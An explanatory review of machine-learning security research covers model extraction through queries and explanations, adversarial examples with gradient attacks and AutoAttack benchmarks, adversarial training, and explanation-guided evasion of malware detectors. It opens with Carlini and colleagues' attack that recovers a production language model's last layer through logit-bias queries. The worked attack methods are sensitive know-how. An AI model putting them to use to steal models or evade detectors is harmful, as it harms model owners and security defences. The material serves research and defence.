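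In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the difference between a model's width and its vocabulary size. If a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, every reply contains five scores, all mixtures of the same two internal numbers. Once the attacker has two independent replies, any third reply is a weighted sum of them. To find a real model's width, the attacker sends more random prompts than the width could plausibly be and counts how many replies are independent. Rounding makes this count inexact, so the attacker measures how strongly each independent pattern appears in the replies and looks for a sudden drop.

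For the open model Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the method's estimate of the width was off by one. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose official width is 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The same calculation gives the weights of the last layer multiplied by an unknown square matrix. This is a larger version of the rescaling problem, since the earlier layers could undo the multiplication without changing any output.

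No commercial service that the team knew of returned all the scores. OpenAI returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to chosen tokens to make them more or less likely. An attacker could keep the most likely token as a reference and add a large bias to four others to push them into the top five. The attacker could then subtract the bias to get their scores relative to the reference, and repeat this with other tokens until the list was complete.

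The team ran the attack on OpenAI's models with the company's permission. Finding the width of ada (1,024) cost $1, and extracting its last layer cost $4. For babbage (width 2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. Finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost $200, and OpenAI confirmed the width but asked the team not to publish it. The team did not extract that model's last layer, which it estimated would cost about another $2,000 in queries.

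After Carlini, Paleka and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One option was to stop customers from using biases and log-probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities completely would not prevent extraction, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias needed reveals the token's score. The best version of this method takes about 3.7 queries per score. Removing the bias setting would stop these attacks, but customers use it to control what the model writes. The team suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of those uses.

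### How far this is from a full copy

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past the last layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered. The layer-by-layer attacks on ReLU networks do not recover the other layers either, because they rely on tiny changes to the input and a language model accepts only whole tokens. Language models also use other activation functions, and components such as attention that the attacks can't handle.

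Low numerical precision is another obstacle. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules out the polynomial-time attacks for its own larger image networks, partly because the networks use 16-bit arithmetic and the attacks typically need 64-bit. Abad and colleagues have begun to narrow this gap by combining all of a network's outputs instead of using just one, which improved their estimates of the weights, mainly at 32 bits. An attacker who steals the weight file, or measures a chip's electromagnetic emissions while it runs the model, can avoid some of these obstacles.

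Researchers have used queries to fully recover networks with up to around 100,000 parameters. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 28 million times as many. For a model of that size, publishing the parameters gives attackers exact values that none of these query attacks can recover.

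## How much do explanations speed up copying?

The attacks so far use only a model's answers. Many services also return explanations, and some explanations contain quantities that an attacker would otherwise need many queries to work out. If the lender with the four-parameter model returns each applicant's score together with its gradient, a rival can copy the whole model with one query instead of four. Submitting the average applicant returns a score of −1 and a gradient of (2, −3, 1), which are the model's four parameters.

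A lender that reports probabilities reveals just as much. The gradient of the probability p is the list of weights multiplied by p × (1 − p). For the applicant with income 1 and debt 0.5, whose probability is 0.38, the gradient is about (0.47, −0.71, 0.24). Dividing it by 0.38 × 0.62 recovers the weights, apart from rounding.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this observation from linear models to neural networks. They studied gradients because these underlie many saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. The service they considered was hypothetical.

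### Finding hidden units from gradients

Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no constants. A small example with two units is

score = 3 × max(0, income − debt) − 2 × max(0, debt)

As in the layer-by-layer attacks, the attacker looks for bends, where the gradient changes. Milli and colleagues search along a random line through the input space. For this network, a convenient line holds income at 1 and varies debt from −3 to 4. The gradient is (3, −3) at the low end and (0, −2) at the high end, so at least one unit switches in between. At the midpoint, debt 0.5, the gradient is (3, −5). This differs from the gradient at the low end, so the attacker continues in the lower half and keeps halving the interval until it is too short to contain more than one switch. The search narrows to debt 0, where the gradient changes from (3, −3) to (3, −5). A second search starts just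 past that point and finds the change from (3, −5) to (0, −2) at debt 1.

Subtracting the gradients on either side of a switch again gives that unit's weights, up to scale and sign. The difference is (0, −2) for the switch at debt 0 and (−3, 3) for the switch at debt 1.

To settle the signs, the attacker writes down both possibilities for each unit and uses the network's scores to choose between them. The difference (0, −2) could come from max(0, −2 × debt) or max(0, 2 × debt), and (−3, 3) from max(0, 3 × debt − 3 × income) or max(0, 3 × income − 3 × debt). The network's score is a weighted sum of these four terms, with unknown weights. The attacker requests the scores of two applicants from the same linear region, such as (2, 1) and (3, 1), and of their mirror images, (−2, −1) and (−3, −1). Reversing the sign of every feature turns off the units that were on and turns on those that were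 off, so the mirror images' scores depend on the other two terms.

The four scores are 1, 4, 0 and 0. At (2, 1), the terms max(0, 2 × debt) and max(0, 3 × income − 3 × debt) equal 2 and 3, and at (3, 1) they equal 2 and 6. Only the multipliers −1 and 1 produce the scores 1 and 4. The zeros at the mirror images of these points rule out the other two terms, leaving the original network.

With h hidden units, the attacker runs h searches and then needs 2h scores to find the signs. More units put more switches on the line, so each search must narrow to a shorter interval. Each step halves the interval, so the number of steps per search grows only as the logarithm of h. The total is on the order of h log h queries, regardless of the number of features.

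When a service returns only a score, the attacker learns one number per query. A network with d features and h units has d × h + h parameters, so the attacker needs on the order of d × h queries. For 100 units and the 784 pixels of a small image, that is 78,500 parameters. A gradient contains 784 numbers, so the minimum is just over 100 gradients, or about h, and h log h is close to that. An attacker without explanations can still run the same search by estimating each gradient from about d extra scores. The explanation therefore reduces the number of queries by a factor of roughly d.

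The guarantee requires the hidden units' weight lists to be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. It therefore doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than features. The attacker also needs exact gradients at arbitrary inputs.

### Copying image classifiers with gradients

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method with no guarantee. They trained a copy to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs, and measured the copy's accuracy on 10,000 test images.

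On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, copying a convolutional network to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients and 1,000 with outputs alone. Copying a one-layer model took one gradient query instead of 784. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, copying the same convolutional design took 100 queries instead of 10,000. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold.

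The saving in queries also depended on what the attacker knew. Gradients hardly helped when a ResNet-18 copy learned from a VGG11 target, but they still cut the number of queries by a factor of 10 when a VGG11 copy learned from a ResNet-18 target. They helped more when the attacker had no real images. With random noise as input, the copy of the MNIST convolutional network reached 84% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71% after 10,000 ordinary ones.

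These ratios compare replies of very different sizes. A gradient for an MNIST image has at least 784 numbers, while an ordinary reply has at most ten, one for each digit. Ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, and a thousand ordinary replies contain at most 10,000. Much of the hundredfold reduction in queries comes from fitting more information into each reply. Needing fewer queries helps if the service limits them, but it saves little money, since 1,000 queries would have cost 50 cents at Google's 2016 minimum price.

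The savings are larger for data-free attackers, who need the target's gradient to improve the generator that produces their queries. They normally estimate the gradient through repeated queries, but *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2021) obtains it from the explanation. In published CIFAR-10 results reported in the review *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), an earlier data-free attack reached 81.1% accuracy after 20 million queries. MEGEX matched that accuracy with 2.5 million queries and reached 91.6% after 20 million.

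At Google's old price, this cuts the cost of matching the earlier attack to $1,250. The saving matters less to attackers who can use a public image generator, as Oliynyk and colleagues did, because they need only thousands of queries.

MEGEX did less well when the service processed its gradients before releasing them. SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly altered versions of an image, and Integrated Gradients combines the gradients at points along a path from a baseline image to the real one. Both helped the attack on pictures of clothing and house numbers but were less effective on CIFAR-10. Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients. They used gradients as extra training targets, and smoothing probably harms that use less than it harms MEGEX's use of gradients to steer a generator.

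### What one counterfactual reveals

A counterfactual explanation contains no gradient, but the attacker can sometimes work one out from it. The lender refuses the average applicant, and the nearest applicant it would approve, measured in a straight line, is at (2, −3, 1)/14. That means about 0.14 more income, 0.21 less debt and 0.07 more job tenure. (Strictly, this point lies on the boundary, and approval starts just beyond it.)

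The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and the weights point in the same direction, so the rival can use the three changes as weights. The score must be 0 at the counterfactual, so the constant is −1/14. Multiplying these numbers by 14 gives the lender's parameters, but the rival does not know to multiply by 14, because the scale stays unknown, as it does with labels. With labels alone, the rival needed about thirty queries to reach the same result.

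*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proved that the result depends on how the service measures distance. One exact counterfactual is enough to copy any linear model if the distance measure is smooth, as straight-line distance is. If the lender instead adds up the sizes of the changes to each feature, the smallest total change that wins approval lowers only debt, the feature with the largest weight, by 1/3. This gives the rival one point on the boundary but not the other weights.

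In a second reply, the lender approves an applicant with income 1 and says it would refuse the same person at debt 1/3, so one unit of income offsets 2/3 of a unit of debt. Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough to copy a model with p features, provided the first applicant is not already on the boundary.

| What the lender returns | Queries needed to find the boundary |
|---|---|
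| Labels | About 30 |
| Scores | 4 |
| Nearest counterfactual, adding up the changes | At most 4 |
| Nearest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Score and gradient | 1 |

Some services might add a safety margin to each counterfactual, so that a small later change in the applicant's finances doesn't undo the approval. Otto and colleagues find that an attacker then needs an ordinary label query alongside each counterfactual, which doubles the total number of queries when distance is measured by adding up the changes. They assume that the attacker knows the size of the margin and the distance measure, can submit any real numbers, and always gets the exact nearest point. If a lender rounded its advice to the nearest $1,000, the guarantee would no longer hold, although the rival would still learn roughly where the boundary is.

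People who can't choose their queries also learn from the replies. If the lender refuses the average applicant and approves one with income 1, it must refuse one with income −1 whatever its weights are, because a linear score changes at a constant rate along a line. Otto and colleagues give formulas for all the decisions that can be deduced from a set of replies in this way. A counterfactual determines many decisions, since everyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same decision as the applicant.

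### Training on counterfactuals

When the boundary is curved, attackers usually train a copy on the counterfactuals. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used each counterfactual as an additional labeled example. *Watermarking Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) points out that each query then supplies two training examples, so the attacker needs half as many queries for a training set of the same size.

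Oksuz and colleagues report that the copies reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries on Adult, a US census data set for predicting income. The attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features were related, yet the attack could beat a conventional one that used eight times as many labels and whose attacker knew the full distribution. Using several varied counterfactuals per query improved the copies further.

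Training on such pairs can put the copy's boundary in the wrong place. If the lender judged applicants only on income, with a cut-off at 0.5, it might tell someone with income 0 that 0.51 would be enough. A copy trained on these two examples could put the cut-off anywhere between them, and many training methods would choose a point near the middle, around 0.25. In *DualCF*, Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) also request the counterfactual of the counterfactual. Here that might be 0.49, so a copy that fits both counterfactuals would put its cut-off between 0.49 and 0.51. This method used queries more efficiently in their experiments, but they did not prove a limit on the number needed.

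### Recovering a whole tree

An attacker can use counterfactual explanations to copy a decision tree exactly. Khouna and colleagues treat the input space as a box, query its centre and ask for the nearest counterfactual, which is the closest input in the box that gets a different decision. They split the box at the value where the decision changed and repeat the process in each part. If a part contains no counterfactual, every input in it gets the same decision.

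The small tree from earlier approves only applicants with debt up to 0.6 and income above −0.2. Both features run from −3 to 3, so the attack starts at the centre of that box, (0, 0), which the lender approves. The nearest refusal is at income −0.2, so the attacker splits the box there. The low-income part contains only refusals. The centre of the other part, at income 1.4 and debt 0, is also approved, and its nearest refusal is just above debt 0.6. Splitting there leaves one part with only approvals and one with only refusals.

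The attack took five queries and did not have to search for each cut-off by halving or use confidence values to tell leaves apart. The copy tests income before debt, the reverse of the original, but both give the same output for every input.

Khouna and colleagues also used the attack on random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. Copying forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on the COMPAS data took between 74 and 148 queries on average, even though some forests had more than 9,000 nodes (tests and leaves). The data has only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so large forests contain a lot of repetition. The attacks that train on counterfactuals reached 98% to 100% fidelity on test data, but used 3,000 queries. The new attack's main advantages were that it needed far fewer queries and its copies were provably exact.

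The number of queries can grow quickly with more features. Someone who already knew a tree with 20 cut-offs might need only 41 queries to confirm it. In the worst case, the attack needs 241 queries if the cut-offs are spread evenly over two features, and 118,097 if they are spread over ten. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method based on splitting boxes can guarantee better. In their experiments, the attack's advantage over path finding was also smaller for large trees with many features.

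A more serious limitation is that the service must return the nearest counterfactual within a region the attacker chooses, and confirm when none exists. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that deployed explanation services rarely do this. The experiments therefore show what an attacker could learn from an unusually informative service.

### Choosing queries with feature importance

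Commercial platforms more often explain a prediction by listing the features that mattered most. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) lists Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft among the providers that use one or both of two popular methods, LIME and SHAP. LIME makes small changes to an input, records how the model responds, and fits a simple linear model to the responses. SHAP assigns each feature a share of the prediction. By default, LIME also sorts numeric features into ranges, and its explanation includes the endpoints of the range that contains the input's value.

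AUTOLYCUS uses these explanations to choose the next query. In one example, a decision tree recommends oranges for a plot of land where the humidity is 91.71. LIME lists humidity as the most important feature, with a range boundary at 88.50. The attacker changes the humidity to 88.49, just across the boundary, and queries the model again. SHAP provides no boundaries, so the attacker instead changes the important features by a fixed step. After collecting enough labels, the attacker trains a copy of the same model type as the target.

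For a decision tree trained on 150 iris flowers, AUTOLYCUS produced a copy that matched the original on all test inputs after 10 queries, compared with 246 for path finding. For a tree trained on Adult, AUTOLYCUS reached 93.7% fidelity with 1,000 queries, while path finding took 18,323 queries and produced an exact copy. For a logistic regression on Adult, AUTOLYCUS reached 99.8% fidelity with 1,000 queries, and the AUTOLYCUS paper lists 1,485 for equation solving. That figure comes from Tramèr and colleagues' attack on Amazon's service, where binned inputs raised the count. Equation solving needs far fewer queries without bins, but it relies on exact probabilities, while AUTOLYCUS uses only labels and explanations.

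The attack failed on images because the importance of a single pixel is too little information for choosing what to try next. Complicated trees were also a problem because the attacker needed a larger and more varied set of starting examples.

### Are the explanations responsible?

AUTOLYCUS differs from the earlier attacks in more than its use of explanations. It also chooses queries differently and accepts approximate copies, so its lower query counts don't show how much the explanations contributed. In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring the marginal leakage, which compares the same attacker with and without the explanation:

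marginal leakage = success(outputs, explanations, prior knowledge, query budget) − success(outputs, prior knowledge, query budget)

Success could mean fidelity after a fixed number of queries, for example. The review covers 25 studies, 13 of them on extraction and most of the others on exposing private data. Many of the studies changed the attack method or the attacker's data when they added explanations. One study better isolated the effect of explanations by training copies of image classifiers to reproduce the target's explanations as well as its predictions. The explanations raised the copies' accuracy by up to 1.3 percentage points on MNIST and 9.3 on CIFAR-10.

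Magara and colleagues ran a test of this kind on AUTOLYCUS itself, using six data sets and five types of model. Using the features that SHAP ranked highest, instead of randomly chosen ones, lowered average fidelity by 0.16 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Individual results ranged from a gain of 9.8 points for one decision tree to a loss of 11.2 for a logistic regression trained on the same mushroom data. LIME's ranking did not help on average either.

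LIME's range edges raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average, and by 41 points for a logistic regression that recommends crops. But by default, LIME puts these edges at the quartiles of a background data set, the values that divide the data into four equal groups, so the edges would be the same for any model. The attacker gained just as much by computing quartiles from its own data. For the crop model, one example of each crop was enough. The service's edges were clearly better, by about five points, only when the attacker's data left out more than half of the classes.

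Magara and colleagues then built CUTPURSE, an attack that requests no explanations. It uses its own quartiles and searches for the boundary between inputs with different labels. It averaged 80.1% fidelity, compared with 76.3% for AUTOLYCUS with LIME, but did worse than AUTOLYCUS on categorical data, where quartiles mean little.

Both figures are low compared with what equation solving can achieve. On Adult, CUTPURSE used up to 1,000 queries to copy a logistic regression with 11 features and reached 86.4% fidelity. The service in these tests also returned probabilities, and if those were exact, Tramèr and colleagues' method would need twelve queries for a perfect copy. An owner who releases exact probabilities for such a model therefore gains little protection against copying by withholding LIME's edges.

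The test covers default settings on tabular data, and it doesn't show that gradients or counterfactuals are harmless. Unlike quartiles, both depend on the model. An attacker can get much of the same information without them by sending more queries, so these explanations mainly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model.

### When more detail leaks less

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on whether it preserves the particular quantity that the attack relies on. Oksuz and colleagues reject the rule that richer explanations always leak more. Without such a rule, an owner can't trade detail against secrecy on a single scale. More detail did help attackers in several studies, including the one that offered varied counterfactuals. But an explanation can be useful to a person while leaving out the numbers an attack needs, as MEGEX found with processed gradients.

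Counterfactuals provide another example, because making them less exact can help one attack and stop another. Khouna and colleagues gave the two older attacks, which train on counterfactuals, either exact nearest points or rougher ones from a program called DiCE. The rougher ones usually produced better copies, probably because they were more varied and did not all lie right next to the boundary. The attack that splits boxes, however, needs the exact points.

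The attacker also has more than one way to get an explanation. The review lists five:

| Source of the explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The target service | It explains the attacker's own query |
| The attacker | The attacker computes an explanation from the service's answers or from a copy |
| Another person's report | Someone shares, leaks or steals a customer's explanation |
| Privileged access | A developer uses information available during training |
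| A published summary | The owner releases a simple model that approximates the secret one |

Nearly all the extraction studies assume that the service provides explanations for the attacker's queries. If the service turns that feature off, the attacker can still compute explanations with LIME, which needs only the model's answers. The attacker must then send the many queries that the service would otherwise have run internally. In one of the image studies, explanations that the attackers computed themselves gave part of the advantage that the service's explanations did.

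## What do the parameters add when an attacker wants to make a model err?

The lender's four-parameter model gives the average applicant a score of −1, which means a refusal. Suppose an attacker can change each of the three features by at most 1/6 of a unit. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker moves each feature by the full 1/6 in the direction of its weight's sign, so income goes up, debt goes down and job tenure goes up. The score rises by (2 + 3 + 1) × 1/6 = 1, which brings the applicant exactly to the boundary. Someone who doesn't know the weights might instead move all three features up by 1/6, which changes the score by (2 − 3 + 1) × 1/6 = 0.

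Knowing the signs of the weights matters more when there are more features. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear model gives each number a weight of 1 or −1. If the attacker moves every number one small step in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by 3,072 steps. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by about 55 steps, the square root of 3,072. An attacker with the parameters can therefore move the score about 55 times as far with changes that are equally hard to see.

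### Following the gradient

For a neural network, the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights. This is usually the gradient of the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, while the attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to increase it. The attacker's problem is to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

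where x is the original input, y is its correct label, δ is the list of changes, f is the model and L is the loss. As Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) explain in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, the limit ε keeps the altered image looking like the original. Without it, an attacker could "fool" the model by destroying the picture.

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, δ = ε × sign(gradient). On the loan model this is the plan described above, and no other change within the limit does better. On a network it can fail, because the gradient describes the function only near the starting point. Suppose a small network computes

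score = 2 × income − 6 × max(0, income − 0.1) − 0.1

The score rises until income reaches 0.1 and then falls. An applicant with income 0 scores −0.1, and the attacker can change income by up to 0.2. The single step raises income by the full 0.2, which takes it past the peak to a score of −0.3.

Projected gradient descent takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. With steps of 0.05, the attacker reaches income 0.1 after two steps, and the lender approves the applicant with a score of 0.1. The general rule is

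new δ = clip(δ + η × sign(gradient at x + δ))

where η is the step size and "clip" moves any feature that has gone past the limit back to it. The attacker usually starts from a random point within the limit. The basic iterative method, which Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) use in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, is nearly the same but starts from the original input.

Optimisation-based attacks, such as one by Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability* (Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual approach, which is to combine the size of the change and a penalty for failing to fool the model into one quantity, then minimise it. As with the lender's nearest counterfactual, the change found depends on whether the attacker measures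 distance in a straight line or adds up the changes to each feature.

### How often full access succeeds

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust, since a better attack might have worked. Researchers therefore test image models with AutoAttack, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls the current standard tool. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes, one searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses only the scores the model returns. The model counts as robust on an image only if all four fail.

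Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish AutoAttack results in *RobustBench*, a public benchmark. Their documentation includes a small demonstration on 50 images and one defended model. Ordinary projected gradient descent reduced its accuracy to 58%, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks reduced it to 52%. The benchmark's tables give these results, from tests on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 ImageNet images:

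| Images | Limit per colour value | Model | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Most robust | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Undefended | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | Most robust | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each one by up to about 3% of its range. That is enough to make the undefended CIFAR-10 model misclassify every image it would otherwise get right. Against the most robust model, an attacker with the same access succeeds on only about a fifth of those images. The defence works less well on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, where the most robust model's accuracy falls from 75.22% to 42.66% under attack.

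These accuracies can only go down as attacks improve. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that one CIFAR-10 model has 75.28% accuracy under attack, but the benchmark's tables give 73.10%. The benchmark's policy is to look for the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found, which may explain the difference. Some defences do come with a mathematical guarantee, but Fenaux and colleagues consider them often impractical because they need so much computing.

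Croce and colleagues generally exclude defences that use randomness, have gradients of zero or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Such defences often obstruct gradient attacks without making the model much harder to fool. An attacker who has the parameters can look for another way to choose changes to the input. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026) used SHAP's feature scores for this in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*. Their attack caused errors more reliably than the fast gradient sign method, particularly when the model's gradients were hidden. However, the fast gradient sign method takes only one step and is a weak baseline.

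### What adversarial training costs

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. In symbols, training chooses the parameters θ to

minimise the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If attackers could change each feature of a loan application by 1/6, they could shift any score by up to 1. Adversarial training would favour weights that leave fewer borrowers close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it.

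Repeatedly solving the inner problem slows training, and the resulting model is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 defended models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where he had figures for exactly the same architecture, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, both at the 8/255 limit. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. This loss of accuracy isn't visible in the table above because the most robust ImageNet model there has a larger and newer design than the undefended one. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison was 91.0% accurate.

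The protection also depends on how the image is changed. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the undefended model was 74.4% accurate, while three defended models were 22.0% to 38.8% accurate. (Adversarial training helps on average across all the types of image damage in that collection.) An attacker who doesn't have to keep every pixel close to its original value may therefore find weaknesses that the table does not measure.

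### Are interpretable models easier to fool?

People can attack a published interpretable model without any software. A loan applicant can see from the weights that debt matters most. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output is flat between cut-offs, but an applicant can read the cut-offs and work out what to change. In the small tree described earlier, an applicant with average income and a debt of 0.62 only has to reduce the debt to 0.6. An attacker with software gains much less from being able to read the model, since software can follow the gradient of a network that nobody understands. For that attacker, the size of the change the model can withstand matters more.

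Simple models have an advantage here because they often use few features. An attacker can spread a change to an image over thousands of values, but the loan applicant had to shift each of three features by a sixth of a standard deviation, which could be a noticeable sum of money. However, a model with few features may rely heavily on one of them, and a lender has no original application to compare with the altered one.

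In *CARE*, Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested 12 classifiers on the same computer-network traffic data, which had 80 features. When the attacker could change each feature by at most 0.05, the fast gradient sign method succeeded 6.2% of the time against logistic regression and 93% to 99% of the time against four neural networks. Projected gradient descent also succeeded 6.2% of the time against logistic regression, as expected, because a single step is already the best one against a linear model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that logistic regression was the most robust model they tested.

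That conclusion depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Two other gradient attacks, JSMA and DeepFool, succeeded 98.4% of the time against the same logistic regression, about as often as against the neural networks. For these attacks, the researchers limited the total change across all features to 1, so the attacker could apply it all to one feature. In the loan model, changing every feature by 0.05 moves the score by at most 0.3, but changing debt alone by 1 moves it by 3. A linear model can therefore resist many tiny changes and still be fooled by one large change. Gradient attacks did not apply to the decision tree, but three attacks that only send queries succeeded against it 99.7% of the time.

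Interpretable models also differ in how much accuracy they lose under attack. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025) reports tests on 27 tabular data sets in which the attacker's changes were confined to the region between similar training examples. Under the stronger of two attacks, the average accuracy of logistic regression fell from 79.5% to 68.4%, that of decision trees from 78.3% to 56.4%, and that of Howso, a method that predicts from similar past cases, from 81.9% to 59.6%. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes a query-based attack for credit-card approvals and other tabular data that worked on both classical models and modern transformers.

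Hoedt and colleagues came closer to a matched comparison. They trained networks to rate the emotions in film music. One version first predicted seven qualities that musicians can recognise, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then computed the emotions from them with a linear formula. Another had the same architecture, including a layer of seven units, but was not trained to make those units represent anything in particular. They trained each version ten times and attacked it with the basic iterative method. The attack increased the interpretable version's errors significantly less than the other's, and the interpretable version was about as robust as the adversarially trained networks.

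The comparison matched the models' architectures but not their training data. Both were trained on the 360 film-music excerpts, but the interpretable version was also trained on musicians' ratings of 5,000 clips, which might explain some of its robustness. The interpretable version was also slightly less accurate to begin with, with an average correlation of 0.67 with the human emotion ratings, compared with 0.70 for the other model.

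Only the last step of this network is readable, because an ordinary opaque network computes the seven qualities from the sound. *Towards White Box Deep Learning* (2024) argues that image models sold as inherently interpretable often contain an opaque network too and inherit its weaknesses. It also gives an example of a model that is interpretable but not robust. Robustness may improve interpretability more than the reverse, since *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) cites several findings that adversarially trained models are easier to interpret.

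None of these experiments compares a fully readable model with an equally accurate opaque one, using the same data, the same limits and the best available attack on each. Pachl, Langer and colleagues, who reviewed research up to March 2024 in *A View on Vulnerabilites*, also concluded that researchers still needed to evaluate the vulnerabilities of models such as decision trees. The existing results don't show that interpretable models are generally easier to fool or generally safer.

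### Using explanations to evade malware detectors

Malware writers have a stronger motive to fool a classifier than most people who alter photographs, but they have less freedom. A program must still run and do its damage after the changes, and many of the features a detector measures depend on one another. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues tested attacks on real Windows programs, the strongest reduced a detector's success rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. Attacks that used the detector's parameters were generally more effective than those that didn't.

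Each change takes work and risks breaking the program, so it helps to know which features matter most. Rosenberg and colleagues got this ranking from explanations of a neural network they had trained themselves. They altered the highly ranked features that they could change safely, then tested the programs on a different detector, a large collection of decision trees. They ran the attack on 97,570 malicious programs that this detector had caught before the changes. For comparison, they also chose the features in random order.

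| What the attacker's network had in common with the detector | Success with explanations | Success with random order |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and features | 37.7% | 36.4% |
| Features only | 34% to 35% | 11.5% |
| Some of the features | About 34% | 0.1% |

With the same data and features, explanations made almost no difference to the success rate, though they reduced the average number of altered features from 4.1 to about 3.5. They seem to have helped greatly in the other two cases, but the results for the random order are puzzling. A random order doesn't depend on training data, so giving the attacker different data shouldn't have cut its success rate from 36.4% to 11.5%. The detector was also trained on half as many programs, but its accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points. An unlucky random order could have caused the drop, in which case the benefit of explanations is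 smaller than the table suggests.

Rosenberg and colleagues warn that people who favour interpretable classifiers should weigh the greater risk of attack. Their experiment doesn't test that risk, because the target detector was not interpretable and released no explanations. The attackers generated explanations only for their own network, so the detector's owner could not have prevented the attack by withholding explanations.

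In *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors using Control Flow Graphs*, Wheeler, Aryal and Gupta (2026) gave the attacker full access to a detector that reads the names of the functions a program calls. The attack used integrated gradients to find the names that made a program look malicious, replaced them with invented ones, and repeated this for up to five rounds. On average, it succeeded on 88% to 91% of programs when the detector was trained on about 7,700 files, and on 62% to 70% when it was trained on about 119,000. The paper's higher figures leave out programs in which the method found nothing to replace.

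These results are for altered lists of function names, not working malware. Wheeler and colleagues think someone with the source code could make matching changes to a real program, but that this might break programs in which many functions had to move. They report no comparison with randomly chosen replacements, so some of the success may come from removing any familiar names, not specifically the ones the explanation picks out.

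The owner's explanations add little for an attacker who already has the parameters, because the attacker can run integrated gradients and similar methods alone. Explanations can still make an attack more efficient. *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks* (2021) describes using them to see which changes helped and to improve the next attempt, and Pachl and colleagues report that image attackers can alter fewer pixels by concentrating on the important ones.

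Explanations can also mislead an attacker who relies on them. In *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove that one common version of SHAP can credit features that a model never uses if they correlate with features it does use. Changing only those unused features would not change the detector's output.

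## How much protection does hiding a model give?

If the owner keeps the parameters secret, an attacker can't follow the model's gradient directly, but can query the model to look for useful changes to the input, or develop the attack on a surrogate model. Secrecy protects the model only to the extent that both methods are slow, expensive or unreliable.

### Finding adversarial examples through queries

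Estimating one full gradient from scores takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 150,000 for a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet image. Attackers can avoid most of these queries because they don't need the exact gradient.

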